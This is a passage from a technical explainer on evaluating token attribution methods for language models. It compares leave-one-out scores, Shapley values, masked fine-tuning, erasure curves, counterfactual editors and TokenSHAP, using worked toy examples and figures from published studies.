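The method starts from RoBERTa, whose original training included the mask token. That training masks only about 15% of the tokens, whereas an erasure test masks up to 100%. The model is also likely to lose its ability to handle the mask token during fine-tuning, the further training that turns it into a classifier. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask tokens in half of the examples in every fine-tuning batch. For each of these examples, they draw a rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They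 leave the other half intact so that the model still learns to classify normal text.

This did not reduce accuracy on intact text in any of the 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger of the two RoBERTa models sometimes failed to train properly on two of the bAbI tasks.

They then checked whether the model treated masked text as normal. One check used fully masked text, which gives the model no information except the length, so always predicting the most common label is roughly the best it can do. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, so they were reacting to the mask tokens themselves. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

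The other check is a statistical test called MaSF, which a different group had developed for images. It looks for unusual values inside the network:

1. For each number in each layer's vectors, take the largest value over all the positions in the text.
2. Compare that value with the values from a separate set of texts, masked at random as in training. The share of those texts with a value at least as extreme gives a p-value, which is small if the new value is unusually high or low.
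3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across layers, and finally across all the test texts.

Step 3, the last step, uses standard formulas to correct for the number of comparisons. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 768 numbers per position, which makes more than 9,000 comparisons. Without the correction, several hundred of them would look abnormal by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even for an ordinary text.

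Madsen and colleagues ran the test on texts masked according to each importance method, since masking the most important words differs from masking at random. The texts passed consistently only with masked fine-tuning. On one small dataset, they also passed with the ordinary model, perhaps because its fine-tuning was too short to erase what it had learned about the mask token. On a few datasets, fully masked texts failed even after masked fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a lack of such texts in the comparison set. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because this kind of test can detect strangeness but can't rule it out.

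### Measuring the area between two curves

With such a model, the erasure test needs no retraining. Madsen and colleagues mask a tenth of the tokens at a time, recompute the scores after each step, and plot the accuracy alongside that for random masking. The result is the area between the two curves (ACU):

$$\text{ACU} = \sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{x_{i+1}-x_i}{2}\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]$$

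Here $x_i$ is the fraction of tokens masked at step $i$, $b_i$ is the accuracy after random masking and $p_i$ is the accuracy after masking by rank. A positive area means that masking by rank lowered accuracy more than random masking did. The paper also reports a relative version, RACU, which divides ACU by the area for a ranking that immediately lowers accuracy to its fully masked level.

The following invented example has only two steps:

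| Tokens masked | Random | Absolute ranking | Signed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| 100% | 51 | 51 | 51 |

The absolute ranking has an ACU of 10 points, and the signed ranking has 35. The area for the supposedly ideal ranking is 25.25, so the relative scores are 40% and 139%. The signed ranking can score above 100% because it lowers accuracy below 51%, the level with no words.

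The real results show the same pattern. These are for RoBERTa-base on SST2, a two-label version of the Stanford film-review sentences:

| Method | ACU (points) | RACU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 106% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 55% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45% |
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 40% |

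*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proposes using beam search to find an order in which to remove tokens. The search builds the order one token at a time, keeping the most damaging partial orders at each step. It can beat leave-one-out because it measures the effect of removing tokens together.

The two columns together show how much the signed scores gain from pushing the model toward the wrong label. Since an ACU of 51.6 is 171% of the ideal ranking's area, that area is about 30 points. Masking by signed leave-one-out therefore kept accuracy, on average, more than 21 points below the fully masked level of about 51%. The model was right only about 30% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. A plain gradient can't produce this effect because it has no sign to separate words that support a label from words that count against it.

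A fair comparison should therefore use one kind of score. Absolute leave-one-out scores lead the absolute plain gradient by 4.4 points, while signed leave-one-out scores lead it by 39.4. The lead also depends on the task. On the second bAbI task, leave-one-out practically tied with integrated gradients among the signed scores and with the plain gradient among the absolute ones.

Using these figures to compare different models is riskier still. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns against it, citing evidence that even untrained models can score well above random masking in such tests.

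### Is the test circular?

Leave-one-out scores come from masking tokens, and the test evaluates them by masking tokens in the same model, so their good results are unsurprising. Madsen and colleagues expected them because these methods make use of the model's training with masks.

They begin their defense by defining a token as important if masking it hurts the model more than masking a random token does. Under that definition, a method that measures the effect of masking measures importance. The usual objection to such methods is that masked text is unfamiliar to the model, and masked fine-tuning is meant to remove this problem for both the scores and the test. They also see an advantage in using masking for both. Since the test takes little compute, one can search directly for the ranking that does best on it, as beam search does.

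They did not show experimentally that masked fine-tuning makes leave-one-out more faithful. That would require running the same test on an ordinary model, where they consider the test invalid.

Zhou and Shah make the circularity precise by proving that leave-one-out is the best possible method on two simple tests. The first test measures how often removing the top-ranked token changes the label. The second measures how closely the ranking of tokens by score matches their ranking by the effect of removing each one alone. Because no method can beat leave-one-out on either test, winning one is not evidence that leave-one-out is a good method.

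Unlike leave-one-out, the usual erasure test removes many tokens together. Zhou and Shah ran this test on an ordinary RoBERTa classifier for film reviews, measuring the average drop in the predicted label's probability as they deleted each method's top-ranked words. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, slightly behind integrated gradients at 0.525, even though leave-one-out is based on removal and integrated gradients uses gradients instead. Both were well behind LIME, which scored 0.682 and fits a simple linear model to the effects of many random removals.

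The SST2 experiment answers part of the objection, because leave-one-out could have lost. Instead it beat gradients, which shows that masking one token at a time predicted the effect of masking many tokens better than gradients did. But the experiment can't show that masking is the right way to define importance. Zhou and Shah observe that one can construct a test that ranks any given attribution method first, and they recommend judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task.

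They also checked whether beam search merely exploits its test, and found no strong evidence that it was tricking the model. It was competitive where the correct answer was known and did well on average on several other measures, but most of those other measures also rely on removing words.

### Fluent replacements for autoregressive models

Masked fine-tuning requires a model that already has a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could train autoregressive models with one too, or tell a chatbot in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted, but they leave this to future work.

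*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) changes the text instead of the model. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the important words so that the result is still normal text. During training, the editor reconstructs a labeled text from its label and the words left after 5% to 50% of the tokens are hidden.

To test a ranking, they mask the top 10% of the tokens and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If "A dull but beautiful film" is classified as positive, the editor might produce "A dull but pretentious film". If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. The best ranking is the one that changes the prediction with the fewest masked tokens.

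They compared the editors with older removal methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One had been fine-tuned on the task, and the other was the general version that follows instructions. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of a sample of 200 original sentences. The figures below are for film reviews, with leave-one-out scores choosing the tokens, averaged over replacement levels from 10% to 50%:

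| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | General Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Token for unknown words | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Hiding from attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Editor (Pythia-2.8B) | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 2.0% | 10.9% |

Only the editors produced text that the general model usually treated as normal. Deletion was the least bad of the other methods here, but it reached 81.4% when a different attribution method chose the tokens. For this model, the editors also largely ranked the same attribution methods best in the test, while the other replacements gave inconsistent rankings.

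The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model resistant to damaged text, but they also cite a finding that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize odd text. The damage may still have affected which label the fine-tuned Gemma chose, even though it no longer showed in the model's probabilities.

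This test is also relevant to the circularity objection, because it ends with a real word in every position. Leave-one-out no longer had a clear lead. With the smallest editor, flipping the fine-tuned model's answer on film reviews took 33.5% of the tokens under a plain gradient ranking, 35.5% under leave-one-out and 44.6% under a random ranking. Integrated gradients took 45.7%, no better than random, though this version used only five steps along its path. With the general model, leave-one-out did best on the same reviews, at 40.8% against 44.8% for random. On news articles, no method consistently beat random.

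However, the editor also adds evidence for another label as it removes information, so the test finds the positions where a new word could change the answer. The word "film" might rank high because "failure" would fit in its place, even if the classifier ignores "film" itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor may change the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

### Recent practice

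Other researchers use a "soft" erasure test, which still zeroes embeddings but does so at random, with a probability that depends on each token's importance score. Huang and Chan found that methods giving higher scores overall keep or remove more tokens, and may do better for that reason alone. Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. Both rank the tokens identically, but if each score is the probability of keeping that token, the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.89.

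Their correction raises each method's scores to whatever power makes the average equal a chosen target. With a target of 0.5, the second method's scores are raised to the power ½ and become the same as the first's. Huang and Chan applied the correction to the Llama and Mistral language models and found no method that was best at identifying tokens sufficient for the output. The correction equalizes how much each method removes, but it doesn't make a vector of zeros any more familiar to the model.

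Autoregressive models still have no standard removal method. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) deletes tokens, while *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with whitespace and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces them with padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts in a batch. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of the prompt with the token that marks the end of a text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many implementations prefer a stand-in token because it keeps the length stable. But a stand-in can carry its own meaning. For example, an end-of-text token in the middle of a prompt may lead the model to treat everything before it as a separate document.

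## Redundant and interacting words

In the earlier example review with "waste", "awful" and "boring", each complaint could have a leave-one-out score close to zero because the other two remained. No removal method can fix this, because it comes from removing only one token at a time. Two toy classifiers show how large the resulting errors can be. Both output 1 for a negative review and 0 for any other.

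The either-word classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "awful", "boring" or both. Given "An awful, boring film", it outputs 1, and removing either word doesn't change this because the other remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of 0, the same as "film", even though the output depends only on these two words.

The both-words classifier outputs 1 only if a review contains both "falls" and "flat". Given "The joke falls flat", it outputs 1, and removing either of those words reduces the output to 0. These two words each score 1, so the scores add up to 2, which is twice the output.

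Redundancy causes the same problem in models for tables of data. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study, explains that a variable's leave-one-out importance can be zero when the other variables contain the same information. So a score of zero for a word can mean either that the model ignores the word or that another word can take its place.

### Contributions of sets of words

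To compare leave-one-out scores with Shapley values, it helps to split the output into contributions from sets of tokens. Let $f(T)$ be the output when only the tokens in the set $T$ remain, and suppose that the output for an empty text is 0. (If it isn't, one can subtract it from every output.) Each set $S$ then has a contribution $m(S)$, defined so that the output for any text is the sum of the contributions of all the sets it contains:

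$$f(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} m(S), \qquad m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. For a single word, $m$ is the output for that word alone. For a pair, it is the output for the pair minus the two single-word contributions, so it measures the effect the words have only in combination. Game theorists call $m(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend.

The output on the full input is the sum of $m(S)$ over every set. Removing token $i$ eliminates exactly those sets that contain it, so the leave-one-out score is the sum of their contributions:

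$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S)$$

A token's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that token is added back to the text. The average is taken over every possible order of adding the tokens back, starting with none, and each token always returns to its original position in the sentence.

The contribution $m(S)$ enters the output only when the last member of $S$ returns, so that token gets all of it. In a random order, each member of $S$ is equally likely to be last. On average, each one therefore gets an equal share:

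$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The toy classifiers give these results:

| | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ of each word alone | 1 | 0 |
| $m$ of the pair | −1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1 − ½ = ½ | 0 + ½ = ½ |

In the either-word classifier, each word alone produces the full output, so adding their individual contributions counts that output twice. The pair's contribution of −1 corrects for this. Leave-one-out includes the whole −1 in each word's score, so both words score 0.

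Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove both formulas, along with similar ones for twelve other methods. Their example is a classifier that recognizes a study room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a desk, lamp and book together add another 2, so the output is 5 when all three are present. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, which add up to 9. The Shapley values are 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp, which add up to 5.

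Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should divide each joint effect exactly once among the inputs that produce it. Shapley values and integrated gradients do this, and leave-one-out does not. But the requirement depends on the assumption that an explanation has to divide up a total. Taking the book out of the room lowers the output by 5, not by 3⅔.

### Leave-one-out as one term of the Shapley value

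The Shapley value can also be written as a weighted average of a token's effects on all possible fragments of the text. For an input of $N$ tokens, Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give this form:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

When $S$ contains all the other tokens, the binomial coefficient is 1 and the bracket is the leave-one-out score. That score therefore has a weight of $1/N$, the probability that token $i$ returns last. In a 50-token review, this is 2% of the total weight. The token's effect on an empty text accounts for another 2%, and its effects on the fragments in between account for the remaining 96%.

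Gevaert and Saeys also prove that the Shapley value is the only score with four properties:

- The scores add up to the total output.
- A token that changes the output by the same amount in every fragment gets that amount.
- Relabeling the tokens doesn't change their scores.
- If one function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Leave-one-out has all of these properties except the first. The proof starts from functions like the both-words classifier, which output 1 only when every word in some set is present. The words in the set are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets an equal share. Every other function is a weighted sum of such functions, so the last property determines its scores.

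The Banzhaf value, which Gevaert and Saeys also describe, gives credit to substitutes, although its scores need not add up to the total. It gives every fragment the same weight. If any one of three words is enough for an output of 1, each word has a leave-one-out score of 0, a Banzhaf value of ¼ and a Shapley value of ⅓, so only the Shapley values add up to 1.

### Sampling instead of trying every subset

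Calculating exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model requires its output for every subset of the tokens. A 50-token review has about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ subsets, and evaluating them all would take about 36 years at a million forward passes a second. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard in general and traces sampling-based estimates back to 1960.

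The simplest estimate comes from putting the tokens back one by one in random orders and averaging each token's credit across the orders. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), $m$ orders of $d$ inputs take $md + 1$ model runs. For a 50-token review, 100 orders take 5,001 runs, whereas leave-one-out takes 51.

These estimates are right on average but noisy. In the either-word example, "awful" gets a credit of 1 in about half of the orders and 0 in the rest. The average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. Pairing each order with its reverse can reduce the noise. If "awful" returns before "boring" in one order, it returns after "boring" in the reverse, so its two credits always average ½. The noise cancels less completely in real models, but *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists pairing among several techniques that can make sampling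 substantially more efficient.

Kernel SHAP, another popular method, draws random subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs. It weights the subsets so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values if it used every possible subset. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) explains that pairing helps here too. Drawing each subset along with its complement ensures that every token is present in exactly half of the samples. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the main part of the error in such estimators and chooses the sampling method that minimizes it.

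### Choosing between the two scores

Shapley values are better than leave-one-out for finding words that can replace one another. For example, the system described in *ModelLens* (2026) chooses an AI model for a given task using each candidate's name and written description. Either input helps a lot by itself, but the two largely repeat each other. The Shapley analysis revealed this overlap, which leave-one-out obscured because removing one input left the other available.

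Leave-one-out is better than the Shapley value for explaining what a word does in the text as written. Suppose a classifier's log-odds of "positive" are 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1 for "not good". In "not good", removing "good" raises the log-odds from −1 to 0, so "good" has a leave-one-out score of −1. Its Shapley value is +½, the average of its effect without "not" (2) and its effect with "not" (−1). The signs differ because the Shapley value includes the effect of "good" when it isn't negated.

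Shapley values also depend heavily on unusual inputs. They measure the effect of adding a token back when, on average, half of the other tokens are still missing, so most of the weight goes to fragments much stranger than a review with one word removed. If a model produces unreliable outputs on such fragments, those outputs affect the Shapley values.

Filling the gaps with likely words makes the inputs less strange but can give credit to words the model ignores. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that Shapley values computed this way spread credit among correlated inputs. Suppose a classifier ignores "utterly" in "utterly boring". When "boring" is missing, "utterly" still affects which words are likely to fill the gap, so "utterly" may get a nonzero Shapley value. Its leave-one-out score is zero because replacing only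 "utterly" changes nothing the classifier uses.

*MinShap* (2026) makes a related objection to using Shapley values to decide which inputs to keep. In its example, a second measurement equals the first plus random noise, a third equals the second plus noise, and the outcome equals the third plus noise. The first two measurements add no information about the outcome once the third is known, so their leave-one-out importances are zero. But their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6 respectively, out of a total of 3. Leave-one-out would be better here for dropping useless inputs, provided that the scores are recomputed after each deletion. Otherwise, someone might delete two inputs when either could replace the other but one of them is needed.

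Shapley values are also ambiguous. They are ½ for every word in both toy classifiers, so they can't show whether either word is enough or both are necessary. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the two. A total far below the output suggests that words can replace one another, while a total far above it suggests that they depend on one another. In a long text, however, the two effects can cancel out.

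Removing words in pairs gives more direct evidence:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus \{i,j\}}) = \sum_{S \ni i,j} m(S)$$

This quantity is −1 for the either-word classifier and +1 for the both-words classifier. A 50-token review has 1,225 pairs, so testing them all is practical for a small model. But testing pairs misses groups of three substitutes, because removing any two still leaves the third.

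Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions. That is true of importance in general, but a more specific question often determines which method to use. An editor who wants to know whether deleting one word would change the label needs the leave-one-out score. Someone dividing credit among several sources that repeat one another has a better reason to use Shapley values.

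### Input reduction

Redundancy also affects what happens when someone deletes the words with the lowest scores. In the 2018 paper mentioned earlier, Feng and colleagues used a procedure called input reduction, which removes the lowest-scoring word, recomputes the scores and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One would expect the important words to remain.

They tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about pictures. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact. The procedure reduced one SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose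 from 0.78 to 0.91.

The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. Crowd workers answering them got an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 31.72, compared with 80.58 on the full questions. Other workers compared the shortened questions with versions of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the model's versions 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

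These results come from recurrent networks, not transformers. Feng and colleagues approximated the leave-one-out scores during the reduction by multiplying each word's embedding by the gradient of the output, which takes one forward and one backward pass for all the words. They reported that this selected the same words for removal as computing every score exactly.

Leave-one-out scores can be unstable. In one example, the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the procedure deleted "contest", "advertisement" was the most important word. The procedure then deleted "QuickBooks", the least important word, and "advertisement" became the least important. This is possible because, by the formula for pairs, deleting word $j$ changes the score of word $i$ by the combined contribution of all the sets that contain both. A word with a score near zero can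 therefore still be essential to another word's score.

Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies mainly in the model. In another example, the paragraph describes where two football teams practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model remained just as confident in its answer. A low score for "Broncos" therefore accurately reflects that the model did not rely on the word. This argument is convincing here because no other word in the question identifies the team, so a reader could not tell which team was meant without it. Feng and colleagues add that leave-one-out would miss such a failure if it appeared only after several deletions.

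Feng and colleagues argue that models trained in the usual way never learn to make low-confidence predictions on nonsense. The shortened inputs may also contain real clues from the dataset. When they gave shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. One would expect less agreement if the two models' responses to nonsense were unrelated.

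To fix this, they trained the models further on a mixture of normal and shortened inputs, rewarding high entropy (probabilities spread evenly over the possible answers) on the shortened ones. The models' accuracy on normal SQuAD questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human F1 on the shortened questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the score for full questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect. However, human accuracy fell slightly for SNLI pairs in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

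### Greedy and beam search

Greedy removal deletes the token with the highest leave-one-out score, recomputes the scores and repeats until no tokens are left. Once it deletes one of two words that can substitute for each other, the other gets its full score. A 50-token review takes at most 1,275 forward passes, fewer than a typical Shapley estimate.

But greedy removal may put off removing the substitutes for a long time, since neither scores well at first. Suppose that a classifier's output is 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "boring", plus 0.1 if it contains "long". With all three words present, the output is 0.7. Greedy removal starts with "long", the only word with a positive score. A beam search that keeps two partial orders at each step finds a better order here:

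| Order of removal | Output after one removal | After two | After three | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: long, awful, boring | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Beam of two: awful, boring, long | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

After one step, the beam contains "long", with a loss of 0.1, and "awful", with a loss of 0. At the second step, adding "boring" after "awful" brings the losses to 0.6, more than any order that starts with "long". With a beam of one, the search would have discarded "awful" after the first step. In a longer text, a larger beam can fail in the same way if enough other words have small effects.

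A search can also start with no features and add them one at a time, as *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) does using a measure of robustness. For the toy classifiers, adding whichever word raises the output most has the opposite strengths. It finds "awful" immediately because that word is enough alone, but it can't find "falls" because adding "falls" to an empty text changes nothing. The beam search that Zhou and Shah tested optimizes comprehensiveness and sufficiency together, so it can detect both patterns.

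The sentences averaged 19 words, which gives more than $10^{17}$ possible orders. Greedy search took 0.38 seconds and a beam of 100 took 4.37 seconds. Beam search did well in the erasure tests described earlier, but it produces only a ranking, so it can't show whether one word matters slightly more than the next or ten times as much. It might also rank a word highly because of its effect in one particular fragment, whereas Shapley values average over many fragments.

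Hase and colleagues could search every possible set of important tokens only for inputs of about ten tokens or fewer. One of their alternatives for longer inputs is a local search, which repeatedly tries sets similar to those it has already examined.

### Attention and additive scores

The effect of removing several tokens isn't necessarily the sum of their scores, though people often treat it that way. If "awful" scores 0.3 and "boring" scores 0.2, removing both may not lower the output by 0.5. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that the output of a simplified transformer can't be a sum of separate token contributions, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

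The proof uses a text that repeats one word. If an additive model gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, its log-odds rise by 1.5 with every repetition. In a transformer without position vectors, every copy of "perfect" has the same value vector. Attention weights add up to one, so the weighted average of the copies is that same vector, however many there are. The layer's output therefore stays the same, and so does the output of every later layer. As a result, the transformer gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same log-odds, which an additive model could do only if the word's weight were zero.

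The proof doesn't strictly apply to real transformers, which have position vectors. BERT also normally adds a classification token in front of the text, so its input is never just one repeated word. Leemann and colleagues argue that position vectors make little practical difference, because the network would have to learn to undo the softmax for an enormous number of possible texts. They tested this by training unmodified transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. Repeating "perfect" hardly changed the transformers' outputs, while fully connected networks followed the rule well.

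This result means that the sum of several tokens' leave-one-out scores can differ greatly from the effect of removing those tokens together. Each individual score is still correct, because it is a measured difference between two outputs.

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers instead of one. The value $v$ is the log-odds that the token would produce alone, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

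$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

SLALOM has the same form as an attention layer. Suppose "awful" and "boring" each have a value of −3 and an importance of 2, while "film" has 0 for both. The log-odds of "positive" are −2.81 with all three words. Removing "awful" raises them only to −2.64, but removing "boring" as well raises them to 0. SLALOM can therefore represent words that substitute for each other, which additive scores can't.

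In principle, SLALOM needs only $2n - 1$ passes for a text with $n$ different tokens. Running each token alone gives its value, and running pairs of tokens gives their relative importance. Leemann and colleagues found this numerically unstable, so they fit each token's value and importance to a larger sample of outputs. One version uses random two-token texts, and another uses the original text with random tokens removed. In tests that removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. Its advantage in ranking tokens was smaller. On an erasure test with film reviews, its best version tied with sampled Shapley values when results were averaged over BERT, a smaller BERT, and GPT-2.

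SLALOM can't represent every kind of interaction. Its output is a weighted average of the token values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values. The both-words classifier outputs 0 for "falls" or "flat" alone and 1 for the two together, but any weighted average of two zeros is 0. SLALOM also fails on the "not good" example, because −1 does not lie between 0 and 2.

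## Scoring a prompt when the model writes free text

A chatbot usually answers with a passage instead of a label, and removing a sentence from the prompt may change one word of the answer, most of its words, or only their order. A leave-one-out score must express that change as a single number. Researchers either measure how probable the original answer is given the shortened prompt, or generate a new answer and measure how closely it resembles the original.

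### Holding the answer fixed

With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can generate one answer, keep it, and calculate how probable that exact text would have been without part of the prompt. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score of prompt part $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x_{\setminus i}, y_{<t})\Big]$$

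Here $x$ is the full prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the answer's tokens, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before $y_t$. The model doesn't need to generate a new answer, because one forward pass over the shortened prompt with the original answer appended gives all $T$ probabilities.

Suppose that a prompt contains the sentences "The bakery opened in 1990. It is on Mill Street." and asks when the bakery opened. The model answers "In 1990", which counts as two tokens here. The probabilities are invented:

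| Answer token | Full prompt | Without the first sentence | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 1990 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| Whole answer | 0.72 | 0.012 | 4.09 |

Removing the sentence makes the answer 60 times less probable, mostly because the model can no longer predict the date.

Some researchers divide the sum by $T$, which doesn't change the ranking of the prompt's parts for a given answer but dilutes effects confined to a few words. A total fall of 4.09 averages 2.05 per token in this answer, but would average only 0.04 in an answer of 100 tokens. Scoring a single statement avoids the dilution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sums over only the tokens of a chosen sentence and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

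Leaving the earlier part of the answer in place can hide a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the birth year comes from the prompt. When the researcher scores the second sentence, the model can still work out the age from the first, so removing the birth year from the prompt has little effect.

A prompt sentence can also support an answer and still score near zero, because the model had already learned the fact in training. The score measures what caused the answer, not what counts as evidence for it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this to separate knowledge in the prompt from knowledge learned in training. It divides each positive leave-one-out score by the sum of all the positive scores. With $k$ segments in the prompt, a segment counts as a source of the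 answer if its share is at least $1/k$. If no segment qualifies, the method attributes the answer to training. The rule's weakness is that it uses only relative sizes. If any score is positive, at least one segment must reach $1/k$, even if removing it barely changes the answer's probability.

### Comparing regenerated answers: TokenSHAP

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, propose a method that needs only the text:

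1. Split the prompt into $n$ tokens or larger pieces, and generate an answer to the full prompt.
2. Make the $n$ shortened prompts that each lack one token.
3. Add a random sample of other subsets of the tokens. A setting called the sampling ratio fixes the number of shortened prompts as a fraction of all $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets.
4. Generate an answer to each shortened prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer.
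5. For each token, average the similarities for the prompts that contain it, subtract the average for the prompts that lack it, and normalize the results.

The similarity measure is the cosine between TF-IDF vectors. Each vector has one entry per word, which is larger if the word occurs often in the answer and is rare across the texts. The cosine is 1 if two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. It therefore measures wording more than meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" get a high score, while two paraphrases may get a low one.

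The name suggests that these scores are Shapley values, which average a token's effect over all orders of adding the tokens, but the algorithm computes something else. The published version limits the number of shortened prompts to $n$, and the prompts that lack one token already use up that number. As printed, the algorithm never runs any other subset. Its score for token $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\bar{s} - s_i\right)$$

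where $s_i$ is the similarity after removing token $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these similarities. The leave-one-out score is $1 - s_i$, so the two methods rank the tokens identically. Here is an example with invented similarities for the prompt "Name three red fruits":

| Word removed | Similarity to original answer | Leave-one-out score | TokenSHAP before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
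| Name | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.47 |
| three | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| red | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| fruits | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

The word "three" gets a negative score because removing it changed the answer less than removing the average word did. A negative score doesn't mean that the word pushed the model away from its answer.

An earlier version of the paper, from July 2024, has no such limit on the number of prompts. But even with every subset, subtracting one plain average from another gives the Banzhaf value, which weights all fragments equally, and not the Shapley value. (The text of that version also describes a correct Shapley estimate, which draws a random subset size first, but the printed algorithm doesn't use it.)

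Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. A good method should give the inserted words low scores. The average score of the real words exceeded that of the inserted words by 0.033 with TokenSHAP, by 0.019 when they asked the language model Llama 3 to rate the words, and by 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should show no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's margin could be an artifact of the test. An inserted word may also change the model's answer, and then it should get a high score.

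Horovicz and Goldshmidt also compared the estimates with values computed from all the subsets. They reported that accuracy stayed fairly stable at low sampling ratios as long as the leave-one-out prompts were included. Without those prompts, small samples mainly added noise, and accuracy improved only at ratios of 0.4 and above. For a 20-token prompt, a ratio of 0.4 means more than 400,000 generated answers, so in practice the accuracy comes mostly from the leave-one-out prompts.

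### Random variation between answers

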